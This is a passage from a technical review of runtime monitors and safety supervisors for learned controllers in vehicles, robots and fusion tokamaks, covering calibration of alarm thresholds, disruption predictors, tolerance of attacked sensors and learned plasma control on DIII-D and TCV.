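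One of their test cases is an aircraft landing while vehicles move on the ground. Suppose that three of ten recorded vehicles drove from a certain spot onto the runway. The model might put the probability of that move between 10% and 60%, and a thousand records might narrow the range to between 27% and 33%. The monitor uses the noisy observations so far to compute the highest collision risk that any values within the ranges allow. During training, the method also computes the lowest risk and collects more simulated runs wherever the two are far apart.

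In a test with two moving robots, a Markov model with single probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half of the observed sequences, while the interval version almost always overestimated it. The interval version also came closer to an ideal monitor, which knows the true probabilities, than did two methods that learn a risk score directly from data. However, Skurka and colleagues note that one of these two methods was designed for systems without randomness.

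The interval version is more cautious but slower. With about 2,000 states, one estimate took 20 ms, against 1.8 ms for the ordinary Markov model and 0.003 ms for a simple regression. That would still fit into the vehicle's 100 ms cycle. The number of states is a greater obstacle than speed. With about 10,800 states, every learned monitor was far from the ideal one, and with 21,500 states the learning did not finish within 12 hours. The method is also guaranteed to converge only if the designers choose the right state variables. When the researchers withheld some of them in a board-game test, even the interval version underestimated many risks.

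### Robot failure monitors compared

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compares monitors for robot arms that large neural networks control from camera images. Some monitors measure how uncertain the controller is about its next action, for instance by sampling several actions and comparing them. Others measure novelty, or learn a failure score from successful and failed runs. The paper's own system, also called ReAP, learns such a score from images and adds a second network that forecasts what the score will be after the arm makes its next planned movements.

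The table covers one controller, π0.5, which succeeded in 48% of its attempts on eight simulated tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that the monitor detected and the share of successful runs in which it raised no alarm, so random guessing gives 0.5. Alarm time ranges from 0 at the start of a run to 1 at its end, and a missed failure counts as 1.

| Monitor | Basis of the score | Balanced accuracy | Mean alarm time | Running time per check |
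|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | action uncertainty | 0.554 | 0.349 | 224 ms |
| Diff-DAgger | action uncertainty | 0.560 | 0.312 | 776 ms |
| ACCEL | action uncertainty | 0.644 | 0.675 | 88 ms |
| RND | novelty | 0.733 | 0.636 | 83 ms |
| LogpZO | novelty | 0.775 | 0.556 | 77 ms |
| FIPER | novelty and action uncertainty | 0.815 | 0.493 | 225 ms |
| SAFE-MLP | learned failure score | 0.668 | 0.605 | 67 ms |
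| ReAP | learned score and forecast | 0.785 | 0.306 | 81 ms |

For monitors that require the controller's output, the running times include the controller's 67 ms. The part of ReAP that uses only the current image takes 10 ms.

STAC and Diff-DAgger give early alarms but are barely more accurate than guessing, and a monitor that raised alarms at random near the start of every run would also be early. FIPER is the most accurate here, but its alarms come later than ReAP's. Diff-DAgger also needs 776 ms for one check, during which the vehicle would travel 15.5 m.

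Novelty was an unreliable predictor. On another set of tasks, LogpZO reached a balanced accuracy of 0.862 with one controller and 0.531 with another. ReAP's forecaster does appear to use the planned movements, since substituting movements from a different run lowered its combined score for accuracy and earliness from 0.683 to 0.618. On a real robot arm, ReAP had the best combined score in two of three tasks, and SAFE-MLP beat it at folding cloth. The monitor only recorded its alarms in those trials, so nobody knows how many failures a timely response would have prevented.

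### Setting the threshold

Conformal calibration sets the score threshold for an alarm with a guaranteed limit on the false-alarm rate. Suppose engineers collect 99 successful runs that they did not use for training. They record the highest score in each run, sort the 99 values and take the 95th smallest as the threshold. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most 5%. For n runs and a tolerated false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

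The argument works for any score, but a bad score leads to more missed failures because calibration on successful runs limits only false alarms.

The guarantee assumes that deployment runs are like the calibration runs. Calibration on dry roads gives no guarantee in rain. Retraining the nominal controller changes its behaviour, so it requires new calibration runs. New runs are needed too once the supervisor starts to intervene, because its interventions change how the runs unfold. The assumption also fails if a sensor deteriorates or an attacker alters its readings. Even when it holds, 5% is an average, and the rate could be 1% by day and 20% at night.

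The guarantee can cover a single check or a whole run, and Liu, Qing and colleagues calibrated their monitors both ways. A pointwise threshold limits false alarms separately at each moment of a run. Different runs can cross it at different moments, so many more than 5% of successful runs may trigger an alarm at some point. If every check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 checks, which the vehicle makes in ten seconds, would be 63%. Consecutive checks usually resemble one another, which lowers this figure by an amount that can't be calculated from a per-check guarantee. Calibrating on the highest score in each run, as in the example above, makes the guarantee cover the whole run.

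### A guarantee for a run without end

Some systems run for months, longer than any set of calibration runs. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives a false-alarm bound that holds however long the system operates. The certificates are for systems with random disturbances, and each is a function of the state whose value must fall, on average, by at least a set amount per step. A single step without that drop may be chance, so the monitor accumulates evidence over many steps by placing imaginary bets.

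In their example, a robot climbs a hill towards a target. The certificate is the robot's remaining distance to the target, and it is valid if the robot slips backwards in no more than a quarter of its steps. The monitor starts with one unit of money. Suppose it stakes half of its money on every step, winning 75% of the stake if the robot slips and losing 25% if it does not. A slip then multiplies the money by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. If one step in four is a slip, the average factor is 1, so the bets bring no expected gain. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, so an alarm at that level has a false-alarm probability of at most 5% over the entire run. If the robot instead slips in half of its steps, the money typically reaches 20 units after about 32 steps.

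Small violations take much longer to detect. When Giacobbe and colleagues weakened a simulated controller by 5%, the certificate was invalid at every step, yet no version of the monitor raised an alarm in more than 19 of 50 runs. When they weakened it by 20%, every version detected the violation in all 50 runs, but median detection times ranged from 1,349 to 2,264 observations, or about two to four minutes at ten measurements a second. Violations that occur only in certain states are even harder to detect. For a simulated building with an 8% heating loss, a version that gave more weight to evidence from similar states detected the fault in all 50 runs, while versions without that weighting never detected it. Such a monitor could be used to detect worn brakes on a vehicle, but it is too slow to check whether the next command is safe.

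### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms if hazards are rare. Suppose a system runs for 10,000 minutes, about a week, and a hazard occurs in 10 of them. A monitor that detects 95% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe minutes would produce about 100 false alarms and 10 correct ones.

- Correct alarms: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- False alarms: 0.01 × 9,990 = 99.9
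- Precision, the share of alarms that are correct: 9.5 / 109.4 = 8.7%

The supervisor thus receives about 14 false alarms a day, and fewer than one in ten alarms is real. Even a 100% detection rate would raise the precision only to 9.1%. To make half of the alarms correct, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% per minute. Requiring two alarms in a row would easily achieve this if false alarms were independent, but a dirty camera lens, for example, tends to cause the same error in consecutive checks. Waiting for a second alarm also leaves less time to act.

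Whether 9% is acceptable depends on the response. Fourteen slight reductions in speed a day may pass unnoticed, but fourteen emergency stops would make the vehicle unusable and could cause accidents. The calculation also shows why test-set results can be misleading. If half of the test cases are failures, as in the robot-arm comparison, a monitor with the same two rates has a precision of 99%.

### How well predictors detect plasma disruptions

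Fusion researchers have faced this problem for decades. *A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus* gives a detection rate of 82.4% and a false-positive rate of 16.5% on that Chinese device. Koshizuka and Yaguchi ran a stricter test on recorded data from three other tokamaks. They counted a disruption as detected only if the alarm met their 40 ms deadline, and they fixed the threshold in advance so that about 1% of safe discharges (single runs of the plasma, usually lasting seconds) would trigger an alarm. Their main method trains a network to estimate whether a disruption is near, using a target value that rises gradually as the disruption approaches.

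| Tokamak | Disruptions detected in time | Precision | False alarms per 24 hours of safe plasma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcator C-Mod (US) | 23% | 36% | 1,549 |
| DIII-D (US) | 41% | 37% | 238 |
| EAST (China) | 76% | 82% | 52 |

The false-alarm rates in the last column are less severe than they look, because 24 hours of plasma amounts to thousands of discharges. On DIII-D, the rate corresponds to about 14 false alarms in 1,324 safe discharges. Precision on DIII-D is low because Koshizuka and Yaguchi also count late and repeated alarms as false. Their figures imply that most of the false alarms there occurred in discharges that did disrupt.

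A more serious weakness is that performance varies widely with the random seed. Three training runs of the DIII-D predictor that differed only in seed scored 0.10, 0.44 and 0.61 on a combined measure of detection and precision, where 1 is perfect. The three networks ranked dangerous and safe discharges about equally well, so much of the variation probably comes from the threshold. The threshold rests on about seven discharges, 1% of the 664 safe ones in the DIII-D calibration data, so it can easily be set wrong.

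Disruptions are harder to predict further in advance. On DIII-D, the method's ranking score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.93 for a warning of 10 ms, 0.82 for 40 ms and 0.32 for 300 ms. Training for a longer horizon raised the 300 ms score, but to no more than 0.50 on any of the three devices. An older type of model, which estimates the whole distribution of the time until disruption, did worse at 40 ms but reached 0.77 at 300 ms on EAST. A tokamak may therefore need one predictor to trigger the pellets and another to start a gentle ramp-down.

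Detection rates can be meaningless without false-alarm rates. In *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026), the best network detected 60% of 50 disruptions, with average warning times of only about 12 to 20 ms. All 50 test discharges disrupted, so the test could not measure a false-alarm rate. When the researchers deleted half of the measurements at random, detection improved because the gaps looked like sudden drops in current and set off alarms by chance.

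Even the definition of a false alarm is open to dispute. At JET, a large British tokamak that has since closed, *Towards Transparent and Accurate Plasma State Monitoring at JET* (2025) found that false alarms, which were not followed by a disruption, tended to coincide with plasma instabilities that experts had labelled. Counting those alarms as correct lowered the false-alarm rate considerably. Such alarms are useful to a supervisor that can respond mildly, but if its only response is to end the discharge, they waste an experiment.

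### Moving a predictor to a new device

ITER's first predictor will have to be trained largely on data from other machines. Kates-Harbeck and colleagues reported the first substantial success at this in 2019. They measured the chance that a predictor gives a disruptive discharge a higher score than a safe one, where guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on DIII-D reached 0.84 on JET, compared with 0.62 for the best older method. Adding a small number of JET discharges to the training data raised this to 0.91.

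A more recent attempt shows that good ranking does not guarantee usable alarms. In *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor on EAST, using no real disruptions from J-TEXT, a smaller Chinese tokamak, and then tested it on J-TEXT. They then tried to close the gap between the two tokamaks with simulated J-TEXT signals adjusted to resemble real measurements.

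| Test | Disruptions detected | Safe discharges with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| EAST, the home device | 91% | 9% |
| J-TEXT, no adaptation | 79% | 56% |
| J-TEXT, raw simulated signals added | 92% | 73% |
| J-TEXT, adjusted simulated signals added | 69% | 45% |

The adjustment raised overall accuracy on J-TEXT from 50% to 57%. Accuracy can mislead here, because 1,300 of the 1,596 test discharges were safe, and a useless predictor that never raised an alarm would have been right 81% of the time. But the adjusted predictor also raised false alarms in 45% of safe discharges, which is far too many for routine operation. Liu, Xue and colleagues attribute the poor performance to the small number of simulations, which take a great deal of computation to run.

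Even the accuracy achieved on the home device would lead to many false alarms on a future machine. In the lecture *AI-accelerated fusion*, Rea (2026) gives a target of less than 1% of discharges disrupting on next-generation devices. If 1% disrupted, a predictor with a 91% detection rate and a 9% false-alarm rate would catch about nine of the ten disruptions in 1,000 discharges and interrupt about 89 safe discharges.

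Rea lists differences in data between devices as one of the open problems and describes a narrower approach that may transfer better. Her group and its collaborators used records from several tokamaks to build a risk formula only for disruptions caused by excessive plasma density. Compared with the standard density limit, the formula gave a quarter as many false positives in one operating regime and half as many in another. It now runs in DIII-D's real-time control system.

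## When the supervisor's measurements are wrong or attacked

Stopping-distance rules, certified sets and disruption predictors all take measurements as input, so even a correct rule gives a wrong answer if its input is wrong. Suppose the braking vehicle's sensor puts the obstacle 20 m further away than it is. The supervisor brakes when the reading reaches 43.3 m, as the rule requires, but the obstacle is only 23.3 m away, and the vehicle hits it at 15.5 m/s (about 56 km/h). The proof behind the rule is still valid, but it assumes that the supervisor is using the true state.

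Wrong measurements can also trigger an intervention. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* describes a Lufthansa flight from Bilbao on which two of the three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which air meets the wing, stuck at 4.2° and 4.6°. Pen Test Partners' *airbus aoa angle of attack sensor issue* explains that the aircraft discarded the only valid reading because it ignores a sensor that disagrees with the other two. The automatic stall protection then pushed the nose down. According to the German accident investigators, BFU (2015), the aircraft lost 4,000 feet, and normal stick inputs could not stop the protection until the crew switched off two of the three air data units.

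### Errors with a known bound or a known rate

If designers know the largest possible error, they can allow for it in the threshold. Suppose the vehicle's distance reading may be off by 2 m and its speed reading by 0.5 m/s. At a measured 20 m/s, the true speed may be 20.5 m/s, which requires 45.3 m to react and stop. With the 2 m distance error added, the supervisor must brake at a reading of 47.3 m instead of 43.3 m. The guarantee holds as long as the errors stay within their bounds.

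Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, applied this idea to barrier functions. With ε for the largest possible error in the estimated state, the condition becomes

dh/dt ≥ −α(h) + ε(c₁ + c₂|u|),

where c₁ and c₂ depend on how quickly the terms of the condition change with the state. The extra term makes the filter intervene earlier, especially against strong commands, and it vanishes when the estimate is exact.

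A bound is harder to obtain when a neural network estimates the state from camera images, because tiny changes to an image can greatly alter the network's output. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) recomputes the bound in every cycle. A verification tool finds the range of states that the network could output for any image sufficiently close to the one received, and the filter checks the proposed command against the whole range. In simulation, the filter kept a taxiing aircraft on the runway when manipulated images would otherwise have steered it off. Each step took about 0.03 s. The filter has to be more cautious where small image changes affect the estimate more. Its guarantee no longer holds if an attacker alters the image by more than the assumed amount, which someone able to replace the whole image could do.

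Sensor noise often has a known distribution but no strict bound, so safety can be guaranteed only with a certain probability. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how to add up the risks. Suppose there is a 99.9% probability that the estimated range of states contains the true state throughout a journey, and the backup's design leaves a residual risk of 0.01%. If the supervisor accepts only commands that are safe for every state in the range, the risk of a violation is at most 0.11%, whatever the learned controller does.

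Testing each proposed command separately gives a much weaker guarantee, because the chance of wrongly accepting an unsafe command grows with repeated attempts, just as the chance of a false alarm grows with repeated checks. If a planner keeps proposing unsafe commands and the test has an independent 5% chance of accepting each one, the probability that at least one gets through is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after 50.

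Errors chosen by an attacker may have no maximum size and no predictable rate. An attacker who controls a sensor can make it report any value, including one consistent with the other sensors' readings. Any guarantee therefore has to depend on how many sensors the attacker controls.

### How many corrupted channels a monitor can tolerate

Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, worked out this dependence for learned controllers that balance load between the cells of a mobile network. The monitor reads several streams of measurements, called channels, many of which come from handsets that an attacker may own. The paper's theorem covers monitors that hand over to the backup only once the state has left a permitted region. Suppose the attacker can put arbitrary values on q channels. Without noise or reaction delay, such a monitor can guarantee safety if and only if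 the safety-relevant quantity can still be determined after any 2q channels are removed.

Distance sensors on the vehicle show why the number doubles. In each row of this table, the obstacle is really 30 m away.

| Sensors | Corrupted | Readings | What the monitor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 60, 30 | Either sensor could be the false one |
| 3 | 1 | 60, 30, 30 | The distance is 30 m |
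| 3 | 2 | 60, 60, 30 | A majority vote gives 60 m, which is wrong |

If two sensors disagree, the data alone can't show which one is wrong. When up to q sensors may be corrupted, two competing explanations of the data can together treat as many as 2q sensors as faulty, and only a sensor outside both groups can show which explanation is right. Tolerating one corrupted sensor therefore requires three sensors in total, and tolerating two requires five, but the A321 had only three when two of them failed.

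The channels can measure different things, because a model of the plant links them. In a mobile network, for example, load that one cell sheds moves to its neighbours, so past readings from one cell also provide information about others.

The monitor does not need to determine the whole state. In Al-Eryani's simulated ring of six cells with eight channels, the load of every cell could be determined if at most one channel was corrupted. Two corrupted channels were tolerable if safety depended on a single cell, and three if it depended only on the total load. The gain varies with the safety condition and the network. With limits on three alternating cells, the number fell back to one, and in one-way chains the narrower conditions brought no gain. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024) had already shown in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* that ambiguity about the state is harmless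 if it never affects the safety limits.

Errors in the model can also distort the calculated number of corrupted channels that can be tolerated. When Al-Eryani fitted a model to 400 samples from the ring, an exact test gave a tolerance of three corrupted channels, when the true tolerance was one. Tiny fitting errors had made a hidden change in the state appear faintly detectable, though any real noise would have masked it. Designers therefore need to specify how clearly the remaining channels must reveal the state, not just whether they reveal it in principle.

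### When a safe and an unsafe state look the same

If the condition fails, some change in the state is visible on at most 2q channels, and an attacker can make a dangerous trajectory produce exactly the same measurements as a harmless one. In Al-Eryani's construction, the attacker uses the learned controller to push the system in that direction and cancels the effect on the q channels it controls. The effect remains visible on at most q other channels, but the monitor could equally well explain it as an attack on those channels during normal operation.

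In the ring of cells, the attack required corrupting two channels. A monitor that treated the data as coming from the harmless case never intervened, while the true load deviation crossed the safety limit after 16 steps and grew to 53 times that limit. A better detector would not have helped, because the harmless and dangerous cases give it identical data. Even with added random noise, every monitor restricted to those channels must give up either safety, by risking a missed dangerous case, or availability, by interrupting the harmless one.

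However, the attack works only if the learned controller can push the state in the hidden direction, which was impossible in the ring when only one or two cells could be controlled. The attacker also needs an accurate model. In simulations, the attack left a detectable trace in 92% of cases when the attacker's model had a 1% error, and in 76% when the error was 0.5%.

Wan and colleagues extend the argument to states that look similar but not identical. Take a command that is safe in one state and unsafe in another, such as holding 20 m/s with the obstacle 60 m or 30 m away. Let α be the probability that the safeguard permits an unsafe command at 30 m, β the probability that it refuses this command at 60 m, and δ the statistical difference between the data in the two states, from 0 for identical to 1 for perfectly distinguishable. Then

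α + β + δ ≥ 1.

The probability of permitting the command is at least 1 − β at 60 m and at most α at 30 m. These probabilities can differ by at most δ, so α + β ≥ 1 − δ. If the data are identical (δ = 0) and the safeguard may wrongly permit the command in at most 1% of dangerous cases (α = 0.01), it must refuse the command in at least 99% of harmless cases. With δ = 0.5, it must still refuse in at least 49%.

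Safe operation is still possible if designers can show in advance that the dangerous state cannot occur, or if the supervisor can choose a command that is safe in every state it cannot rule out. For example, if the obstacle is either 60 m or 50 m away, holding 20 m/s for one more cycle is safe at both distances, so the supervisor need not know which is correct. When no command is safe in all the states that remain possible, the supervisor has to hand over to the backup.

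### Authenticated data and trusted counters

Cryptographic authentication shows which device sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the content is true. A hacked handset can sign a false report with its valid key. An attacker can also interfere with a sensor before it produces any data. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) cites an attack that used sound to alter a motion sensor's readings.

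An attacker with enough handsets can overload a cell with real traffic, without falsifying any measurements. The monitor still receives accurate data and can respond correctly, but the backup may be unable to handle the load. In Al-Eryani's test, the backup kept the network safe with two extra sessions per period but not with five.

Comparing reports does not solve the problem if all of them depend on channels the attacker can reach. Al-Eryani tested a monitor that gave five software agents trust scores based on how well their reports agreed. It worked against a single faulty agent, whose score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. Under the attack, every agent reasoned correctly from false data, and no score fell below 0.48 as the network left the safe set.

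A supervisor benefits from measurements that an attacker cannot falsify. Base stations compute some counters themselves, such as the share of radio capacity in use. Handsets can influence these counters by generating traffic, but they cannot forge them. Al-Eryani compared different numbers of these trusted counters alongside six channels derived from handset reports.

| Trusted counters | Tolerable corrupted channels, if any channel may be corrupt | Tolerable corrupted channels, if only handset channels may be corrupt |
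|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |

With three counters, the monitor can tolerate six wrong or attacked channels instead of two if it can rely on the counters being genuine. The counters reveal the load in all six cells, so the monitor can ignore every handset channel. With only two counters, the monitor still depends partly on the handsets. Similarly, if a vehicle's own protected sensors are enough to determine the distance, false position messages from other road users can do no harm, however many there are.

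The number three applies only to this small, linear model. Two counters in adjacent cells tolerated two corrupted channels, whereas two on opposite sides of the ring tolerated one. The opposite could be true in another network, so operators have to calculate the best locations for their own. The protection also depends on the base stations not being compromised.

### Acting on every possible state

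More sensors help only if they do not fail together. Three identical sensors exposed to the same weather may all get stuck, while a radar and a camera are less likely to share a fault. When readings from the remaining sensors do not determine a single state, the supervisor can compute every state consistent with the data and choose an action that is safe in all of them.

Tan, Ong and colleagues simulated a vehicle with eight sensors, up to three of which could give false readings. Their program checked every combination of five sensors that could be intact and found four possible states. The filter then chose commands that kept all four within the permitted area. Eight sensors give only 56 combinations, but 30 sensors with ten false ones would give 30 million. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) uses a bound to reduce this computation,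 and *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the method to nonlinear systems.

Tan, Sundar and colleagues tested the approach on a real drone that had to stay within a square six metres wide. They falsified one of two position readings by fixing it at a constant value, scaling it down, shifting it by 1.5 m or adding noise. With an ordinary safety filter, the drone left the square under every attack except the added noise. The new filter brought it back and kept it inside, although the drone stayed further from one edge under the shift attack. If no command was safe for all possible states, the drone received a command to stop. The two readings were software copies of the same signal, so the experiment did not test independent sensors or physical attacks.

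Al-Eryani compared several monitors under the attack on the ring of cells, with the safety limit set at 1.

| Monitor's rule | Largest deviation | Handover to backup |
|---|---|---|
| Accept one possible state, which the attacker can influence | 52.9 | never |
| Fit one state to all the readings | 0.77 | step 14 |
| Intervene when the possible states disagree | 0.23 | step 5 |
| Intervene when any possible state crosses the trigger | 0.58 | step 13 |
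| As above, but without updating old estimates to the present | 18.5 | step 18 |

Fitting a single state to all the readings worked against this attack, but it is not guaranteed to work against others. Intervening when any possible state crosses the trigger is guaranteed to work, provided the true state is among those considered. It also let the learned controller run for eight steps longer than intervening at the first disagreement. The monitor reconstructs the state from past readings, so the calculation must be up to date, as the last row shows.

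Noise enlarges the set of possible states. If v̄ bounds the total noise in the readings and γ measures how clearly the remaining channels reveal the safety-relevant quantity, the possible values of that quantity can differ by up to 2v̄/γ. In Al-Eryani's example, γ is 0.913, and the gap between the normal operating range and the trigger is 0.10. A noise bound of 0.03 gives a spread of 0.07, which fits in the gap. A bound of 0.1 gives 0.22, so the supervisor may intervene while the network is operating normally. The system remains safe with either bound, but with the larger one it may spend much of its time under the backup.

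An attacker can exploit this caution. If a vehicle has two distance sensors, an attacker who controls one can make the vehicle brake at will by reporting an obstacle 30 m ahead on an empty road. The harm depends on how the backup responds. Trusted sensors can prevent attacks that use false readings, but an attacker who influences the learned controller can still push the vehicle's true state to the point where the supervisor has to intervene.

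## Adjusting targets, limits and models before an override is needed

Every intervention has a drawback, whether a fault, an attacker or ordinary operation triggered it. The mildest kind leaves the nominal controller in control and changes only its target, limits, plant model or tuning parameters.

### Lowering the permitted speed

For the braking vehicle, the supervisor can set a speed limit that falls as the gap closes. Suppose the designers want the vehicle to stop with moderate braking of c = 4 m/s² and to keep the full 6 m/s² in reserve. With τ for the 0.5 s reaction delay, the permitted speed at distance d is

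v = c (√(τ² + 2d/c) − τ).

At 60 m this gives exactly 20 m/s, so the limit takes effect at the start of the example.

| Distance to obstacle | Permitted speed | Distance an emergency stop needs | Distance to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 20.0 m/s | 43.3 m | 16.7 m |
| 40 m | 16.0 m/s | 29.3 m | 10.7 m |
| 20 m | 10.8 m/s | 15.1 m | 4.9 m |
| 10 m | 7.2 m/s | 7.9 m | 2.1 m |

If the learned controller keeps to the limit, the vehicle initially brakes at about 3.6 m/s² and never needs an emergency stop. But a learned controller may follow a target badly if such targets were rare in its training. If it stays at 20 m/s instead of slowing, the supervisor has 0.83 s before it must order full braking. The lower limit makes an override less likely, but safety still depends on the override.

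### Regulating the distance to instability

A tokamak's operators face a similar trade-off, because a hotter and denser plasma produces more fusion power but lies closer to its stability limits. *Control and machine learning algorithms for disruption avoidance and proximity control* (Boyer, Rea and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways to avoid a plasma disruption. Operators can make a discrete change, such as abandoning the experiment and shutting down, or the control system can continuously alter the plasma by the smallest amount that keeps it clear of the limits. Barr (2020) proposed that continuous prevention should deal with more than 99% of potential disruptions, temporary cuts in performance with less than 0.9%, and rapid shutdown with less than 0.09%, leaving under 0.01% for mitigation. These figures are goals, and no one has shown that a tokamak can meet them.

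MPC suits continuous regulation because its constraints can describe the stability limits directly. Boyer and colleagues tested this in simulations of KSTAR, a South Korean tokamak. They fitted a simple linear model to a detailed plasma simulation and gave the controller limits on the plasma's stored energy and on its elongation, since a plasma stretched too tall can escape vertically. When the target for stored energy exceeded the limit, the controller held the energy down until the limit rose. When a heating beam failed, the controller changed the plasma's shape to compensate but stayed within the elongation limit. They chose these limits by hand for the demonstration.

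A disruption predictor could supply more realistic limits, but Boyer and colleagues found that plasmas with the same risk score can lie at very different distances from the disruption boundary. Their method therefore evaluates the predictor at many points around the current operating point and fits straight boundaries that separate the safe points from the dangerous ones. It then moves the boundaries inwards by a safety margin and looks for the nearest operating point that satisfies them. With 900 points and three boundaries, one update took about 7 ms. For a recorded DIII-D discharge that disrupted, the method suggested small changes in density and stored energy to maintain the margin, though a recording cannot show how the plasma would have responded.

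Boyer and colleagues recommend that predictors for avoidance rely on quantities that operators can control or at least predict. Rapid vertical movement of the plasma is a good reason to trigger mitigation, but it is a symptom of an instability that grows faster than the magnets' power supplies can counteract. Operators can slow that growth by reducing the plasma's elongation.

### Learned controllers on DIII-D

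*Machine learning control for disruption and tearing mode avoidance* (Fu, Eldon and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller that regulates a risk score directly. It is meant to prevent tearing instabilities, in which magnetic field lines inside the plasma break and reconnect, because these often lead to disruptions. The score, called "tearability", is roughly the probability that a tearing instability will begin within 250 ms, estimated by a set of decision trees trained on almost 4,000 DIII-D discharges. The controller adjusts the power of the neutral beams, which heat the plasma with fast atoms. It raises the power when tearability is below 0.33 and lowers it when tearability is above 0.35, to keep tearability below the alarm level of 0.4.

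In a comparison discharge, beam power rose without this control until a tearing instability developed and the plasma disrupted. With the controller on, the plasma remained stable until its planned ramp-down, but its normalised pressure was about 30% below the other discharge's peak. Fu and colleagues attribute part of this reduction to the predictor. At a threshold of 0.35 it detects only about 65% of tearing instabilities, so the controller has to keep a wide margin.

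Their rule assumes that less beam power means less risk, yet in some plasma states lowering the pressure makes an instability more likely. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, replaced the rule with a neural network that sets both the total beam power and the plasma's triangularity, a measure of its cross-sectional shape. DIII-D's conventional control system still calculated the magnet currents and the power of each beam. During training, a second network predicted the effect of each action 25 ms ahead. With β for normalised pressure, T for tearability and k for a chosen threshold, the reward was

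R = β if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise.

The controller was therefore rewarded for higher pressure only while the predicted risk stayed below the threshold. The researchers tested three thresholds (k) in one discharge each. The plasma lasted until the planned end with k = 0.5 and k = 0.7, although with k = 0.7 the tearability rose to about 0.7 and stayed there.

The most cautious controller, with k = 0.2, lost its plasma. The prediction network would have given 300 ms of warning, and the controller tried to reduce the beam power. But the power was already at a minimum that the operators had set separately to keep the plasma in a high-confinement state, and Seo and colleagues had not included this minimum in the training. Three discharges are too few to establish the best threshold, but they reveal a design error that could recur elsewhere, in which one layer learns to rely on an action that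 another layer does not allow.

*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that combines several learned controllers on DIII-D. The framework checks the measurements, runs the learned models, computes commands and restricts them to permitted ranges. Conventional controllers then carry out the commands.

One controller in the framework responds to tearing risk in steps. When the predicted probability passes 10%, it takes one microwave source off its normal task of driving current and aims it where the instability would form. At 20% it re-aims a second source, and so on. Rothstein, Seo and colleagues report in *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers* that this suppressed tearing instabilities in a type of plasma prone to them, and kept the pressure higher than in an uncontrolled discharge. The warnings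 came more than 100 ms ahead. Re-aiming the microwaves takes about 100 ms to have an effect, which is a good reason to start at a probability as low as 10%.

Another controller uses MPC to regulate density and rotation across the whole plasma, and replans every 20 ms. If an essential measurement is faulty, the affected controller issues no command, and if two controllers' commands conflict, the framework sends neither. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* acknowledges that inaction can be more dangerous than a bad action and suggests adding defaults such as a safe ramp-down.

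### Controlling density on TCV

Plasmas also tend to disrupt when they become too dense, but a plasma that retains its heat well can tolerate more density, so the distance to the limit depends on at least two quantities. In *Applications of a novel model-based real-time observer for electron density profile control*, Pastore, Sauter and colleagues (2026) plot confinement quality against edge density, expressed as a fraction of an empirical critical value. Experiments on two other tokamaks, ASDEX Upgrade and JET, used the same disruption boundary on these axes.

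In one discharge on TCV, a Swiss tokamak, one controller regulated the edge density through the gas supply and another regulated the pressure through a heating beam. The plasma came within about 0.15 of the boundary, in the plane's normalised units, and then moved away. Its density fraction was able to rise from about 0.6 to 1.1 over the experiment because confinement also improved. The controllers followed targets for density and pressure, so they influenced the distance to the boundary only indirectly.

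The experiments also adjusted a model during operation. Every millisecond, an estimator combined a physical model of the density with readings from an interferometer, which measures density along several lines through the plasma. The estimator also used more detailed measurements from a laser system, provided up to 60 times a second, to update the model's assumed balance between particles drifting inwards and diffusing outwards.

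This made the control less dependent on any one instrument. When interferometer channels jumped to false values, the estimator reconstructed the correct signals. But in another discharge, the model failed to converge for about 30 ms, and the estimated density was too low until a new laser measurement arrived. Such an underestimate is dangerous near a density limit, because the controller responds to a low reading by adding gas.

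### Detecting and correcting a gradual loss of performance

Some plants change over days or months, so an MPC controller that once worked well may gradually stop doing so. Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers*, propose a scheme that adapts the controller only when a statistical test finds a problem. They tested it on a simulated district heating network, where MPC sets the temperature of the water leaving the heating station and makes a new six-hour plan every five minutes.

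1. Engineers record a period of acceptable operation, in this case 35 days. From 12-hour windows they calculate eight features: the mean and variance of efficiency, cost, constraint violations and heat demand.
2. During operation, the monitor calculates how far the current features z are from the recorded mean μ. With Σ for the recorded covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together, the distance is T² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ). For a single feature, this is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, it also takes account of their relationships: a high cost is normal when demand is high but suspicious when demand is low.
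3. The supervisor starts to adapt the controller if T² stays above 15.51 for three days. If the features followed a normal distribution, about 5% of acceptable windows would exceed this value. They do not quite follow one, so the threshold is a rule of thumb.
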